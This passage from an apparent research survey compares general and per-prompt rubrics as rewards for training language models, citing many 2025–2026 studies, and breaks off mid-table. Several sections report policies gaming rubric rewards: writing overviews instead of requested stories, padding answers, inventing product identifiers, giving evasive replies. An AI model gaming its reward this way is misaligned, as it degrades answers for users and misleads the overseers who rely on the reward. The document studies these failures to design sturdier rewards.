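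An auditor could read a sample instead. Reading a thousand criteria chosen at random would take about 17 hours and give the share of bad ones to within about three percentage points. But if 5% of all the criteria were wrong, the sample would turn up only about 50 of them, and more than 55,000 would remain in the training data. Li and colleagues use a second language model to check the ARES rubrics, which is much cheaper than human reading, but that model may overlook the same errors as the model that wrote the rubrics.

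With the same 5% error rate, a general rubric of 60 criteria would contain three mistakes. They would distort about the same share of the reward as mistakes in per-prompt rubrics, because each would apply to every prompt. But there would be only three to find, however large the dataset. Generated rubrics may also have a higher error rate than carefully edited ones. *RubricBench* (2026) finds that rubrics written by models remain worse than human ones even when the models get more computation.

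*The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers can revise a rubric's items and adjust its weights, which is much harder to do with a reward model's parameters. This holds for both kinds of rubric, but revising a general one changes the reward on every prompt at once.

Wang and Xiong told their judge to count a rule as satisfied only if the response was also concise. In a run without that instruction, the policy's raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 18.6% to 21.6%, but its length-adjusted rate fell from 21.6% to 16.5%, probably because the policy wrote longer answers. A single edit to the judge's instructions can therefore restrain padding across the whole training set, or encourage it if the edit is careless.

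### How much a general rubric saves

A general rubric saves the work of writing one for each prompt, but this saving is often small. Li and colleagues describe the work of producing their rubrics as negligible, because the model that writes each question and reference answer writes the rubric in the same pass. Judging takes much more work, at about 174 separate verdicts for each group of sixteen responses.

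A general rubric reduces grading work only if it is short. Checking sixty criteria separately would require 960 verdicts, though a judge can also read the whole list at once and give a single answer. Avoiding the work of writing a rubric for each prompt matters more when experts would otherwise have to do it, as 262 physicians did for HealthBench, or when new prompts keep arriving during training.

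### Hand-written principles

Early systems used general criteria because people had to write them. *Institutional AI* (2026) explains that the judge in Constitutional AI received two responses as options in a multiple-choice question, along with one principle drawn at random from the constitution. The probabilities it assigned to the two options became the preference label. Each principle had some influence over many comparisons, but the judge never had to weigh one principle against another within a single comparison.

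DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow used rules more directly. According to Wang and Xiong, researchers wrote rules for its behavior, human raters marked violations, and a reward model learned to predict those marks. Training then combined this reward with one for general preference, and the policy broke the rules less often. OpenAI's rule-based rewards for safety later replaced the human marks with a language model's judgments.

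UltraFeedback used GPT-4 to judge responses to ordinary requests on its four general criteria. This produced nearly 64,000 preference pairs, which many later projects reused. Four broad criteria are easy to remember, but they do little to distinguish a helpful answer from a slightly less helpful one. Later methods try to find more exact criteria by studying which responses people prefer.

### Learning the list from preferences

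*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) learns a general rubric from only 70 preference pairs. For each pair, a language model writes criteria that explain why one response is better. A judge uses those criteria to choose between the two responses. If it picks the wrong one, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times.

This produces a pile of overlapping criteria. To shorten it, the method turns each criterion into a vector, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It then adds criteria one at a time to make the following quantity, the coding rate, as large as possible:

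$$\mathcal{C} = \tfrac12 \ln \det\!\big(I + K/(n\varepsilon^2)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of criteria, each entry of the matrix $K$ is the dot product of two criteria's embeddings, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, set to 0.5. The coding rate is high when the criteria differ in meaning. Two unrelated criteria with embeddings of length 1 give a coding rate of 1.10. Adding a copy of one lowers it to 1.07, because the copy increases $n$ without adding new meaning. On the real data, additional preference pairs soon stopped raising the coding rate, leaving about 60 criteria. A model then grouped these under five headings.

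Xie and colleagues measured what each heading contributes. Coverage is the share of response pairs for which the judge prefers one response when given only that heading, and precision is how often that preference is correct. The last column gives the loss in accuracy when they remove the heading from the full rubric.

| Heading | Coverage | Precision | Loss if removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
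| Factual accuracy and consistency with context | 91.9% | 62.8% | 4.4 |
| Strict compliance with requirements | 85.9% | 59.2% | 3.7 |
| Clarity and structured presentation | 97.9% | 65.1% | 7.1 |
| Comprehensive and coherent coverage | 97.2% | 65.9% | 4.8 |
| Fidelity to narrative and context | 71.9% | 68.2% | 3.7 |

The high coverage supports the claim that the same qualities matter across prompts. But no single heading is very reliable, given that guessing would be right half the time. Clarity also contributes more than factual accuracy, which is worrying in a reward. People may prefer clear answers partly because clarity is easier to recognize than accuracy.

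The complete rubric raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a judge from 75.6% to 82.3% on RewardBench2, which tests whether judges choose the better response. A random selection from the same pool of criteria reached 79.1%, so about half of the gain came from having a list of criteria, however chosen. Five runs on different samples of preference pairs gave similar accuracy, which suggests that the result did not depend on a lucky sample.

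The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% with the rubric, compared with 78.2% for a reward model built on the same base model and trained on 26 million pairs. But across all four benchmarks, the new rubric averaged 84.6%, only slightly more than the 84.5% for an older method of extracting principles.

Xie and colleagues also used their rubric to label preference pairs and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO. The resulting model won 57.0% of Arena-Hard comparisons after adjustment for style, against 48.4% for the model that Viswanathan and colleagues trained with per-prompt checklists. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rates were 42.2% and 37.1%. These figures make a general rubric look competitive, but Xie and colleagues copied the checklist results from the earlier paper instead of repeating the training, so the difference could come from the judge or the training settings. The comparison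 also leaves out the instruction-following benchmarks on which checklists did best.

### Rules alongside a reward model

To get rules for reinforcement learning, Wang and Xiong had DeepSeek-R1 explain the preferences in 256 pairs from UltraFeedback, extract rules from its own reasoning and merge the duplicates. Merging cut such rule sets to 1–2% of their original size. During training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct checked whether each response satisfied each rule. Wang and Xiong multiplied the share of rules satisfied by 10, subtracted 7.5 and added the result to the score from a learned reward model.

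The shift makes no difference in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. The factor of 10 matters because it sets how much weight the rules have relative to the reward model. Wang and Xiong sampled only two responses per prompt, so the advantage depended only on which response had the higher total. The rules could therefore change an update only by reversing the reward model's ranking of the two responses.

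The policy trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 16.8% for the best run without the rules. Wang and Xiong also trained for a second pass over the data to see whether performance would decline. With the reward model alone, the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts began to fall after step 52. It held steady with the rules, but also in a run whose settings they had tuned to control length. Each of these measurements used only 128 prompts, so small differences are uncertain. The experiment supports adding general rules to a reward model but does not show how the rules would perform alone.

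Work on image generation has produced similar methods. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) starts with criteria from 256 preference pairs and uses regression to learn their weights from people's choices, instead of setting them by hand. The regression penalizes large weights, which pushes the weights of redundant or unhelpful criteria to zero. The method then writes new criteria to explain the pairs that the list ranks wrongly.

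*Open Rubric System* (2026) bases its judgments on a single "meta-rubric", refined with preference data. The rubric and the evaluation scripts are public, so outsiders can inspect the standard as well as the scores.

### One list for all tasks, or one for each

A rubric can be general across many tasks or within a single task. Xie and colleagues apply the same list to conversation, mathematics, programming and safety. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses one rubric for all image generation and another for all image editing. Training with the generation rubric raised an image generator's score on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, from 0.66 to 0.80. A shared list can therefore improve how closely a model follows individual prompts, at least when the judge can see the prompt.

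A list for one task can be more exact than a universal one. Wang and Xiong's rules from MT-Bench, a set of demanding multi-turn questions, require code examples to be complete and functional, which would be meaningless for most emails. Xie and colleagues' universal list gave its largest improvement, 6.6 points, in conversation, but only 2.6 in mathematics and 2.1 in programming. That list was learned from conversational data, so one learned from code might do better on code.

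Task lists would still be practical to audit. The ARES prompts fall into ten domains, and reading a list of 20 criteria for each would take about three hours. But someone must decide which list applies to each prompt, and a medical question about an insurance claim could belong to two. Even a good task list cannot include everything. *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews, points out that a fixed list does not adapt to the weakness being discussed or to the evidence in a particular paper.

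### Vague criteria

That limitation is also the main objection to general rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues attribute the poor results of their four-item general rubric to its failure to capture each prompt's requirements and common mistakes. A criterion such as "contains correct information" leaves the judge to decide what is correct and how much each error matters. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore instructs rubric writers not to use words such as "good" or include generic writing advice.

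Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much a list of principles leaves open by applying the same list in two ways. In one, a judge read the whole list and chose the better response. In the other, a model voted for a response under each principle separately, and the majority won. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Much of the decision evidently depended on how the principles were combined, which the list did not specify.

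A rubric with fixed weights specifies how to combine its principles, but the meaning of each principle can still be unclear. Different models cast the same vote on a principle 73% of the time. A single model repeated its own vote 81% of the time, so most of the disagreement occurred even when the judge stayed the same.

Better wording helps somewhat. Clifford and colleagues rewrote weak principles using cases where those principles had succeeded or failed, and agreement between the two methods rose from 73% to 78%. Xie and colleagues put specific checks under each heading, such as telling the judge under factual accuracy to verify names, numbers and dates and to prefer an admission of uncertainty to a guess. In one programming example, the heading on strict compliance led the judge to notice that a function returned the wrong type of value. The list told the judge to look for requirements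 in the prompt, although it did not mention functions.

A general criterion can also be exact, such as "answers the question in the first two sentences", and a per-prompt criterion can be vague, such as "handles the patient's concerns well". The objection is strongest where quality depends on a fact the judge does not know, because rewording the criterion cannot supply that fact.

### One exploit for every prompt

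If a policy learns to satisfy a general criterion without improving its answers, the same trick may work on every prompt. A mistake in a general rubric also pushes the policy in the same direction in every update, whereas mistakes in different per-prompt rubrics push it in different directions and may partly cancel out.

A general rubric can give full reward to a reply that leaves out things the prompt asked for. In the job-offer example, "Thank you, but I must decline" meets all five items of the general rubric because it is accurate, relevant, concise, clear and polite. But it doesn't mention the salary or leave open the possibility of working together later, so it scores only 2.0/3.4, or 0.59, on the per-prompt rubric. A policy trained on the general rubric could learn to give brief, safe replies to every prompt, because a reply that says little has less room for faults. Adding "does everything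 the prompt asks" to the general rubric would fix this, provided that the judge checks carefully.

Per-prompt rubrics don't fully prevent a policy from exploiting the reward. *MetaRubric* (2026), which gives each prompt its own rubric, still warns about generic content that only appears to meet a criterion. To counter this, it trains on pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant fact, such as a person's age, and gives credit only when the response covers and supports what that fact requires. If one model writes all the rubrics, they may also share patterns that a policy can exploit, such as rewarding every additional point a response mentions.

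An exploit that appears across the whole dataset is easier to notice than one that works on only a few prompts. A reader who looks at twenty responses will probably see the same empty phrase or evasive reply, and adding one criterion to the general rubric can penalize it everywhere. This only helps if someone reads responses during training, because the reward will keep rising as the model exploits the rubric.

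### When every response passes

A fixed list may also stop distinguishing good responses from better ones. Suppose a policy improves until each response meets each of five criteria with probability 0.99. If the outcomes are independent, all sixteen responses earn full marks on about 45% of prompts, and those prompts give GRPO no learning signal. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* warns that fixed rubrics can become obsolete in this way as training progresses. Chen and colleagues also cite work that found that fixed rubrics approximate complex reward functions poorly.

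Any fixed rubric has this problem, including one written for a single prompt. With seven criteria instead of five, about 32% of prompts still have no signal. With 60 criteria, the share is close to zero, so the number of criteria matters more in this calculation than whether the rubric is general.

Another solution is to ask the judge which of two responses meets the list better. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* does this and gives a positive reward to the winner and a negative one to the loser, so two good images still produce a training signal. However, the judge may invent a difference between responses that are about equally good.

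Researchers can also revise a general rubric. When Kao and colleagues look for new criteria, they include pairs in which both images score highly but the wrong one scores higher. *RubricOpt* (2026) alternates between training a policy and editing a short rubric, while keeping the preference pairs and the training objective fixed. A person could check every edit to such a short rubric, which would be valuable because the policy trained under the rubric also revises it.

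## The case for combining the two

A per-prompt rubric can list what a good answer to one prompt must contain, and a general rubric can forbid faults that no answer should have. Supporters of combining them argue that each covers what the other leaves out. In the per-prompt rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, 90.2% of the weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for avoiding a fault, so a few general prohibitions could add a lot. How to combine the two is a harder question, because the method determines whether a response can make up for a general fault by meeting enough specific criteria.

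### One requirement on every checklist

In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues noticed that the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response. For example, if a user asks for a story with a lighthouse keeper, a storm and a surprise ending, a paragraph describing such a story mentions all three, and a lenient judge may tick every item on the checklist. The checklist has no item for whether the text is a story, because its writer had no reason to expect anything else.

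To stop this, Viswanathan and colleagues added one "universal requirement" to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight of 100. Under this requirement, the response must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. They followed Sun and colleagues, who met a similar problem in 2023 and gave their reward model three hand-picked instructions in every case.

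The requirement breaks their own rule that each item should check a single thing. A middling score could mean the response wanders off topic or is too casual. The requirement's influence also depends on the rest of the checklist. If there are four other items, each with a weight of 100, an overview that passes those four and fails the universal requirement still scores 80 out of 100, the same as a real answer that misses one specific item. With nine other items, the overview scores 90.

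The method helps by training only on the response pairs that differ most on some item. A pair with one overview and one real answer will probably be kept, as long as the judge notices the difference.

Meta's researchers also responded to reward hacking by adding criteria to discourage the policy from exploiting the rubric. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, including ones from earlier in a conversation. They trained one model on expert-written examples to generate a rubric for each prompt, and another on human verdicts to judge the responses.

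The full method raised the policy's score by 6.7 points on a benchmark of 1,645 prompts with rubrics written by experts. A response passes only if it meets every criterion. He and colleagues report that ablations, in which they removed or changed one component at a time, support their reward design. But the 6.7 points also include the effects of the new rubric writer and the new judge, so they don't show how much the extra criteria contributed.

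### Adding two scores

A trainer can also score the general and per-prompt rubrics separately and add the results. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, a method from Amazon, use the reward

$$R = 0.3\,S_{\text{general}} + 0.7\,S_{\text{prompt}}$$

where $S_{\text{general}}$ and $S_{\text{prompt}}$ are the weighted shares of criteria that the response meets on the two rubrics. Because the method calculates each share separately, the general criteria keep 30% of the reward however long the per-prompt rubric is. The universal requirement, in contrast, loses influence as a checklist grows.

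That 30% may still be too little to stop a serious fault. Of the two emails that decline a job offer, email A invents a rival offer and scores 0.80 on the general rubric and 1.00 on the per-prompt one. Email B omits the salary and scores 1.00 and 0.794, respectively. With weights of 0.3 for the general rubric and 0.7 for the per-prompt one, A gets 0.94 and B gets 0.86, so training would still favor A. The five general criteria share the 0.3, so accuracy adds at most 0.06 to the combined score. B scores higher only if the general rubric has a weight of more than about 0.51.

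Even so, the weighted sum worked well in an experiment with a shopping assistant. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 shopping queries and tested it on 200 others. A per-prompt rubric for someone who wants a light laptop for college might require every suggestion to cost less than $800 and weigh less than four pounds. The general rubric forbids recommending products that do not exist. The table shows average helpfulness across three measures and the rates of three errors.

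| Reward | Helpfulness | Repeated products | Invented product IDs | Wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards only | 54.8 | 2.8% | 11.3% | 0.6% |
| Per-prompt rubrics | 69.7 | 13.2% | 29.5% | 3.5% |
| Per-prompt and 5 general criteria | 68.8 | 1.6% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| Per-prompt and 18 general criteria | not reported | 1.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

Per-prompt rubrics made the assistant much more helpful, but it also invented product identifiers more than twice as often. Zhang and colleagues explain that the assistant could partly satisfy criteria about content by repeating products and making up identifiers. Adding five general criteria aimed at these faults lowered helpfulness by 0.9 points but brought two of the three error rates below those of the run without rubrics. A general rubric alone led to much lower helpfulness, averaging 60.1.

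This is good evidence for combining the two, although Amazon's benchmark is private and the general criteria target the same errors counted in the table. The experiment shows that a general rubric can suppress faults its writers already know about, but it is weaker evidence that one can suppress faults nobody has noticed yet.

The email example and the shopping results are compatible. In the example, the only options are an honest email that omits something and a complete one with invented details. A real policy writes many responses to each prompt (32 in the shopping experiment), and some may be both complete and honest. These score higher than equally complete responses with invented details, even if honesty has only a small weight. The weighted sum is weakest when the policy rarely satisfies both rubrics at once.

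Zhang and colleagues also varied the general rubric's weight, using a newer judge for evaluation. Average helpfulness stayed between 69.0 and 69.6 at weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, then fell to 67.4 at 0.5 and to 59.6 when the general rubric supplied the whole reward. They suggest that the policy already met many of the general criteria before this training. Such criteria cancel out under GRPO, so a general prohibition has little effect until some responses break it. The published error rates don't cover the different weights, so it is unclear whether a weight of 0.1 would have prevented the invented identifiers as well as 0.3 did.

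### When the prompt is too open

General criteria can't make up for per-prompt criteria that fail to distinguish responses, and most of QUBRIC is about avoiding that problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that a very open request allows too many good answers, so the rubric's criteria become vague or arbitrary. They therefore rewrite the request before writing its rubric.

One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A model told only to narrow the question rewrote it to ask about the upper limit in one medical society's 2018 guideline. None of the six resulting criteria separated four sample responses. QUBRIC first collects the main points from several strong models' answers, then builds a scenario around one or two of them. For this question, it produced a case about a powerlifter with an unusually high test result, and 10 of the 13 criteria separated the responses.

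Training on 8,000 rewritten requests raised the score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 71.0 to 76.5. When Zhang and colleagues only polished the wording of the requests, the score fell to 67.1. The full method slightly lowered the IFEval score, from 84.0 to 82.3.

They also distinguish criteria that contain the knowledge needed for grading from those that leave it to the judge. "Explains that water expands when freezing because of hydrogen bonding" contains the knowledge, whereas "gives a scientifically accurate explanation" requires the judge to know the science. Four judges agreed with a reference judge more on criteria that contained the knowledge (an average kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) than on those that did not (0.61), though the second figure is based on only 59 verdicts. Still, many general criteria have to leave the knowledge to the judge, which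 is a reason to give them less weight in a weighted sum.

### Leaving the balance to the judge

General and per-prompt criteria can be combined without fixed weights. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to read general and newly generated criteria together and give each response a single score. The judge weighs the criteria case by case. They cite Gunjal and colleagues' finding that this implicit aggregation worked better than a weighted sum.

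The judge learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, and it scores each response several times. A score for the preferred response earns a reward if it is higher than the rejected response's average score, and a score for the rejected response earns a reward if it is lower than the preferred response's average. In one version, the reward is 1.2 for a margin of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger margin. When Jian and colleagues instead gave a flat reward of 1.3 for any margin, the performance of their 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training. They attribute this to reward hacking, since a tiny margin received the same reward as a clear one.

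They also trained judges with only one type of criterion and tested how often each judge picked the better response on RewardBench.

| Criteria | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 80.4% | 92.5% | 64.7% | 77.0% | 87.2% |
| Generated only | 81.2% | 88.6% | 70.4% | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| Both | 81.4% | 90.8% | 67.5% | 80.3% | 87.0% |

The combination has the best average, but only by 0.2 points, and it does not come first in any category. It looks like a compromise between the two lists. General criteria are better for ordinary chat and reasoning, while generated ones are better for hard chat and safety.

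These are the highest scores each judge reached during training, so they may understate the advantage of combining the two for a trainer who doesn't know when to stop. Jian and colleagues report that the judge with only general criteria peaked early, which they interpret as overfitting to surface features, and that the judge with only generated criteria got worse as training went on.

A finished judge then supplied the rewards for GRPO training, which raised the InFoBench score of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from 66.7% to 84.3%, compared with 79.8% for DPO on the checklist-feedback data. The two runs used different training algorithms as well as different judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing criteria.

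### General guidelines as a veto

Goel and colleagues combine the lists more strictly in their study of research plans. A plan earns credit for a specific rubric item only if the part that addresses the item violates none of seven general guidelines. That part of the plan must:

- handle everything the item asks for
- give specific details
- have no overlooked flaws
- justify its approach
- avoid unnecessary cost and effort
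- raise no ethical problems
- fit with the rest of the plan

They based the guidelines partly on earlier research into common faults in research ideas written by language models.

If $v_{jg}$ is 1 when the part of the plan that addresses item $j$ violates guideline $g$, and 0 otherwise, the reward for a plan with $n$ rubric items is

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \prod_{g=1}^{7}(1 - v_{jg}) \;-\; p$$

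where $p$ is a penalty for breaking the format. One violation makes the whole product zero, so the plan gets nothing for that item, however good the rest of that part is. The arrangement is demanding. If a plan meets each guideline with probability 0.9 and the outcomes are independent, it earns credit for only about 48% of the items.

The veto can succeed on the job-offer emails, where the weighted sum failed. If Email A gives the invented rival offer as its reason for declining, it loses credit for declining the job, and its score falls from 1.00 to 0.71, below B's 0.79. But the judge looks for violations only in the parts of an email that address an item in the per-prompt rubric, so A can keep its full score if the invented offer is in a sentence that no item covers.

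The penalty $p$ enforces another general rule. The policy can reason at any length, but the plan must be no longer than 750 words and appear between the required tags. Breaking either condition subtracts 1 point, which is the full score of a perfect plan. Goel and colleagues added the word limit because plans grew much longer in early experiments. A longer plan is more likely to touch on every rubric item. A program can count words exactly, so the word limit does not depend on the judge.

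For each published paper in the training data, Llama-4-Maverick wrote up to three sets of a research goal, a rubric and a reference solution, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the best set. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning, 6,573 from preprints in eight quantitative subjects, and more from medicine. Because the judge was a frozen copy of the original policy, it tended to be lenient, so Goel and colleagues told it to list a plan's weaknesses before grading. Its verdicts then agreed better with those of stronger models.

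In the expert evaluation, 25 researchers spent 225 hours assessing plans and preferred the trained policy's plans in 70% of comparisons. Three researchers assessed the plans for each goal. When all three agreed, they preferred the trained policy's plan 31 times and the other plan twice. But the average rating rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

The trained policy's plans won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements and 72.5% on soundness. But they won only 43.7% on how clear they were to carry out, and they also did poorly on feasibility. The general guidelines include clear language and economy of effort, so including a quality in the rubric did not ensure that the plans did well on it.

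### What each list contributes

Goel and colleagues then tested the effect of removing one of the lists, using Qwen3-4B as the policy and Qwen3-30B as the judge. They measured the share of rubric items that the resulting plans satisfied on a validation set.

| Training | Items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Specific rubrics only | 19.8% |
| General guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Both, with a penalty for drifting from the original policy | 23.3% |
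| Both, without the penalty | 29.7% |

How much it helps to use both depends on which run is the right comparison. Compared with the run without the drift penalty, dropping the specific rubrics lowers the score by 8.8 points and dropping the guidelines lowers it by 9.9. Compared with the run with the penalty, the losses are only 2.4 and 3.5 points. The larger figures are more likely to be right. According to the appendix, reinforcement learning used no drift penalty, although the description of the two ablations does not mention it. Another ablation, which skipped the selection of training data, scored 28.8%. Goel and colleagues call that a minor loss, which makes sense only if they are comparing it with the 29.7% scored without the penalty.

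The test also favors the combined method. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the validation plans using the same nested scheme, so a plan had to satisfy a specific item and all the general guidelines to earn credit. A policy trained on one list was therefore tested partly on criteria that were not in its training reward. This problem has less effect on the comparison between the two single-list runs, but that comparison doesn't establish which list is better, because the gap between their scores is about the size of the reported error margins.

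Goel and colleagues recognized the problem and had judge models compare the plans directly, using the instructions given to the human experts. The policy trained on both lists won 63.4% of comparisons with the policy trained only on general guidelines, and 69.1% with the one trained only on specific rubrics. This is stronger evidence for combining the two, because the judges did not use the training rubric. However, the combined policy did badly on feasibility, winning only 16.2% and 28.6% of these comparisons, respectively. Using both lists seems to have made plans more thorough but also more complicated.

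Training time may account for some of the difference. The appendix lists stopping points, chosen by validation score, of step 200 for the combined run and step 100 for each single-list run. If the single-list runs did peak that early, that fits Jian and colleagues' finding that judges trained on one type of criterion are less stable.

Some of what the policies learned carried over to other fields. A policy trained on medical papers improved by a relative 15% on machine learning goals, and it did better on the preprint goals than the policy trained on preprints. Goel and colleagues conclude that the policies learn what is generally desirable in a research plan. The shared guidelines could explain this, but so could similar requirements, such as proper controls, that recur across the specific rubrics.

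Model judges disagreed about whether the medical plans had improved. In direct comparisons, GPT-5 preferred the trained policy's plans 60.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred them only 28.5% of the time. Claude may be a poor judge of plans when it has no rubric. On the machine learning goals, it matched the experts' majority preference in 50% of cases, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5.

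### When the judge misapplies a guideline

Goel and colleagues scored the main 30-billion-parameter policy throughout training with two judges: the frozen copy that supplied its reward and Claude Sonnet 4. The frozen copy's scores kept rising, but after about step 120 Claude's scores stopped rising with them. The later plans contained more superfluous details, which the weaker judge may have mistaken for specificity.

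The clearest disagreement was over cost and effort. The frozen copy's scores showed the plans becoming more efficient, while Claude's showed them becoming less efficient. The human experts' low marks for feasibility support Claude's assessment. The rubric already included a guideline against needless complexity, and violating it was enough to fail any item. The judge misapplied that guideline, and another general criterion would not have corrected the error.

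Even strong judges find some of the guidelines hard to apply. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed fairly well on whether a plan handled everything an item asked for, with kappa values of about 0.57 to 0.63. Kappa was below 0.35 on whether the plan contained overlooked flaws or gave a well-justified rationale. A checker can often tell that a component is missing by looking for it, but has to understand the research to recognize a flaw.

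Based on Claude's scores, Goel and colleagues took their main results from the policy at step 100, before the two judges diverged. They note that a developer training a frontier model would have no stronger model for this check and would need human experts instead.

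## How often generated rubrics are wrong or incomplete

Experts cannot write rubrics for a hundred thousand training prompts, so the case for per-prompt rubrics depends on whether a language model can write them. Researchers have tested this by comparing generated rubrics with human ones, checking whether a generated rubric helps a judge pick the better of two responses, and checking whether revising a response to satisfy the rubric improves it. The revision test is closest to what training does, and a rubric can look reasonable on the other two tests and still fail this one.

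### Agreement with human rubrics

*RubricBench* contains 1,147 pairs of responses from existing preference datasets, with a human-written rubric for each prompt. Annotators worked from the instruction alone, so the criteria would not favor either response. Two people wrote each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, keeping only criteria they agreed on. Most rubrics have four to six yes/no criteria. The selection favors hard pairs, such as those where the worse response is longer or better formatted.

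Five published methods for generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human one. Generating more criteria helped only a little. OpenRubric produced an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt, but only about four matched. CheckEval recovered the most human criteria, probably because it starts from broad criteria that people chose.

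A generated criterion can be sensible even if the annotators left it out, so *RubricBench* is too harsh in calling the unmatched criteria hallucinations. The paper also rates how necessary each criterion is, which is a better measure of waste. Of 732 generated criteria, 17.9% received the lowest rating, compared with 10.1% of 574 human ones. Criteria that were both strict and unnecessary made up 13.7% of the generated set and 8.4% of the human set.

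Some generated rubrics reward the wrong response. In one prompt, a user asks for Java code that converts any SQL query into a query for MongoDB, another database system, and handles "all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human rubric requires a response to acknowledge this, state which cases it supports and write code for those. The generated rubric requires a particular software library and treats full coverage as mandatory, so it favors a response that falsely claims to handle everything over one that states its limits and offers a partial solution. Another user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The generated rubric rewards a calculation that assumes 3% and fails a response that asks for the rate.

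Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, compared generated rubrics with physicians' rubrics, mainly for HealthBench conversations. Given only the prompt, Qwen3-14B missed 56.4% of the physicians' criteria, and 55.7% of its own criteria matched none of theirs. These rates depend heavily on the similarity threshold for a match. They use a threshold of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at 0.1 the unmatched share falls to 8.7%. Showing the model physicians' rubrics for similar prompts lowered both rates to about 41% at the 0.2 threshold but produced more near-duplicate criteria.

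Such rates can hide rubric items with reversed signs. In one example, a woman in labor at a rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric includes specific advice, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first. The generated rubric is more general, and all five of its negative items penalize what a good response should do. It assigns −5 points to a response that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care" and −4 to one that does not downplay the urgency. If a judge applies these items literally, a response that does everything on the list gets a total of 0 points, while one that meets the positive items but breaks every safety item gets 17. This kind of mistake may help explain why physicians' own responses averaged −0.035 under rubrics written from the prompt alone, compared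 with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics.

Dhole also tested how specific a human rubric needs to be. Judges from the Qwen family chose between a physician's response and a deliberately poor one. They used five broad criteria, 37 criteria shared across many prompts, a rubric for the specific prompt, or no rubric. They chose the physician's response most often with the per-prompt rubric, and more often with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric. The broad criteria led to many ties because the judges marked both responses as meeting them.

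This result supports per-prompt rubrics written by physicians, but most training doesn't use such rubrics. The test is also questionable. Dhole produced the poor responses by telling a model to satisfy rubrics from unrelated prompts. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, and even the physicians' rubrics favored the physician's response only about 60% of the time.

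Human-written rubrics also have faults, though it is hard to say how many. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five models look for flaws in 1,135 physician-written criteria from HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' chats. By majority vote, the models flagged 55.9% of the criteria as misaligned or too rigid, and they found something missing in 89.1% of the rubrics. But they rarely agreed on which criteria were at fault, and models may be too quick to find flaws. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a mix of expert rubrics and deliberately damaged copies, and it recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

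### Helping a judge choose

A generated rubric could differ from the human one and still lead a judge to the right response, so *RubricBench* also measures how often judges agree with people about which response is better. The table shows results for five of its seven judges.

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric written by the judge | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
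| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Replacing generated rubrics with human ones raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points for all seven judges. The stronger judges gained only about 3 points from writing their own rubrics, so being better at judging did not make them much better at writing criteria. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two randomly chosen human criteria, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric. The pairs are unusually difficult, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts.

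The gap was widest on safety prompts. Judges chose correctly 25% to 39% of the time with generated rubrics, which is worse than guessing, and 89% to 95% of the time with human rubrics. Unlike the human rubrics, the generated ones often did not specify when a response should refuse.

Even with human rubrics, the best judges made the wrong choice about 15% of the time. In one case, a judge noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

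### When a rubric is worse than none

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* reports cases where generated rubrics did harm. One of its two tests, JudgeBench, has pairs of GPT-4o responses to difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. The other, PPE, has 10,200 pairs of responses ranked by users of a public chatbot site. In each case, the judge also wrote the rubrics.

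| Judge and test | No rubric | Rubric from the prompt alone | Rubric from the prompt and sample responses |
|---|---|---|---|
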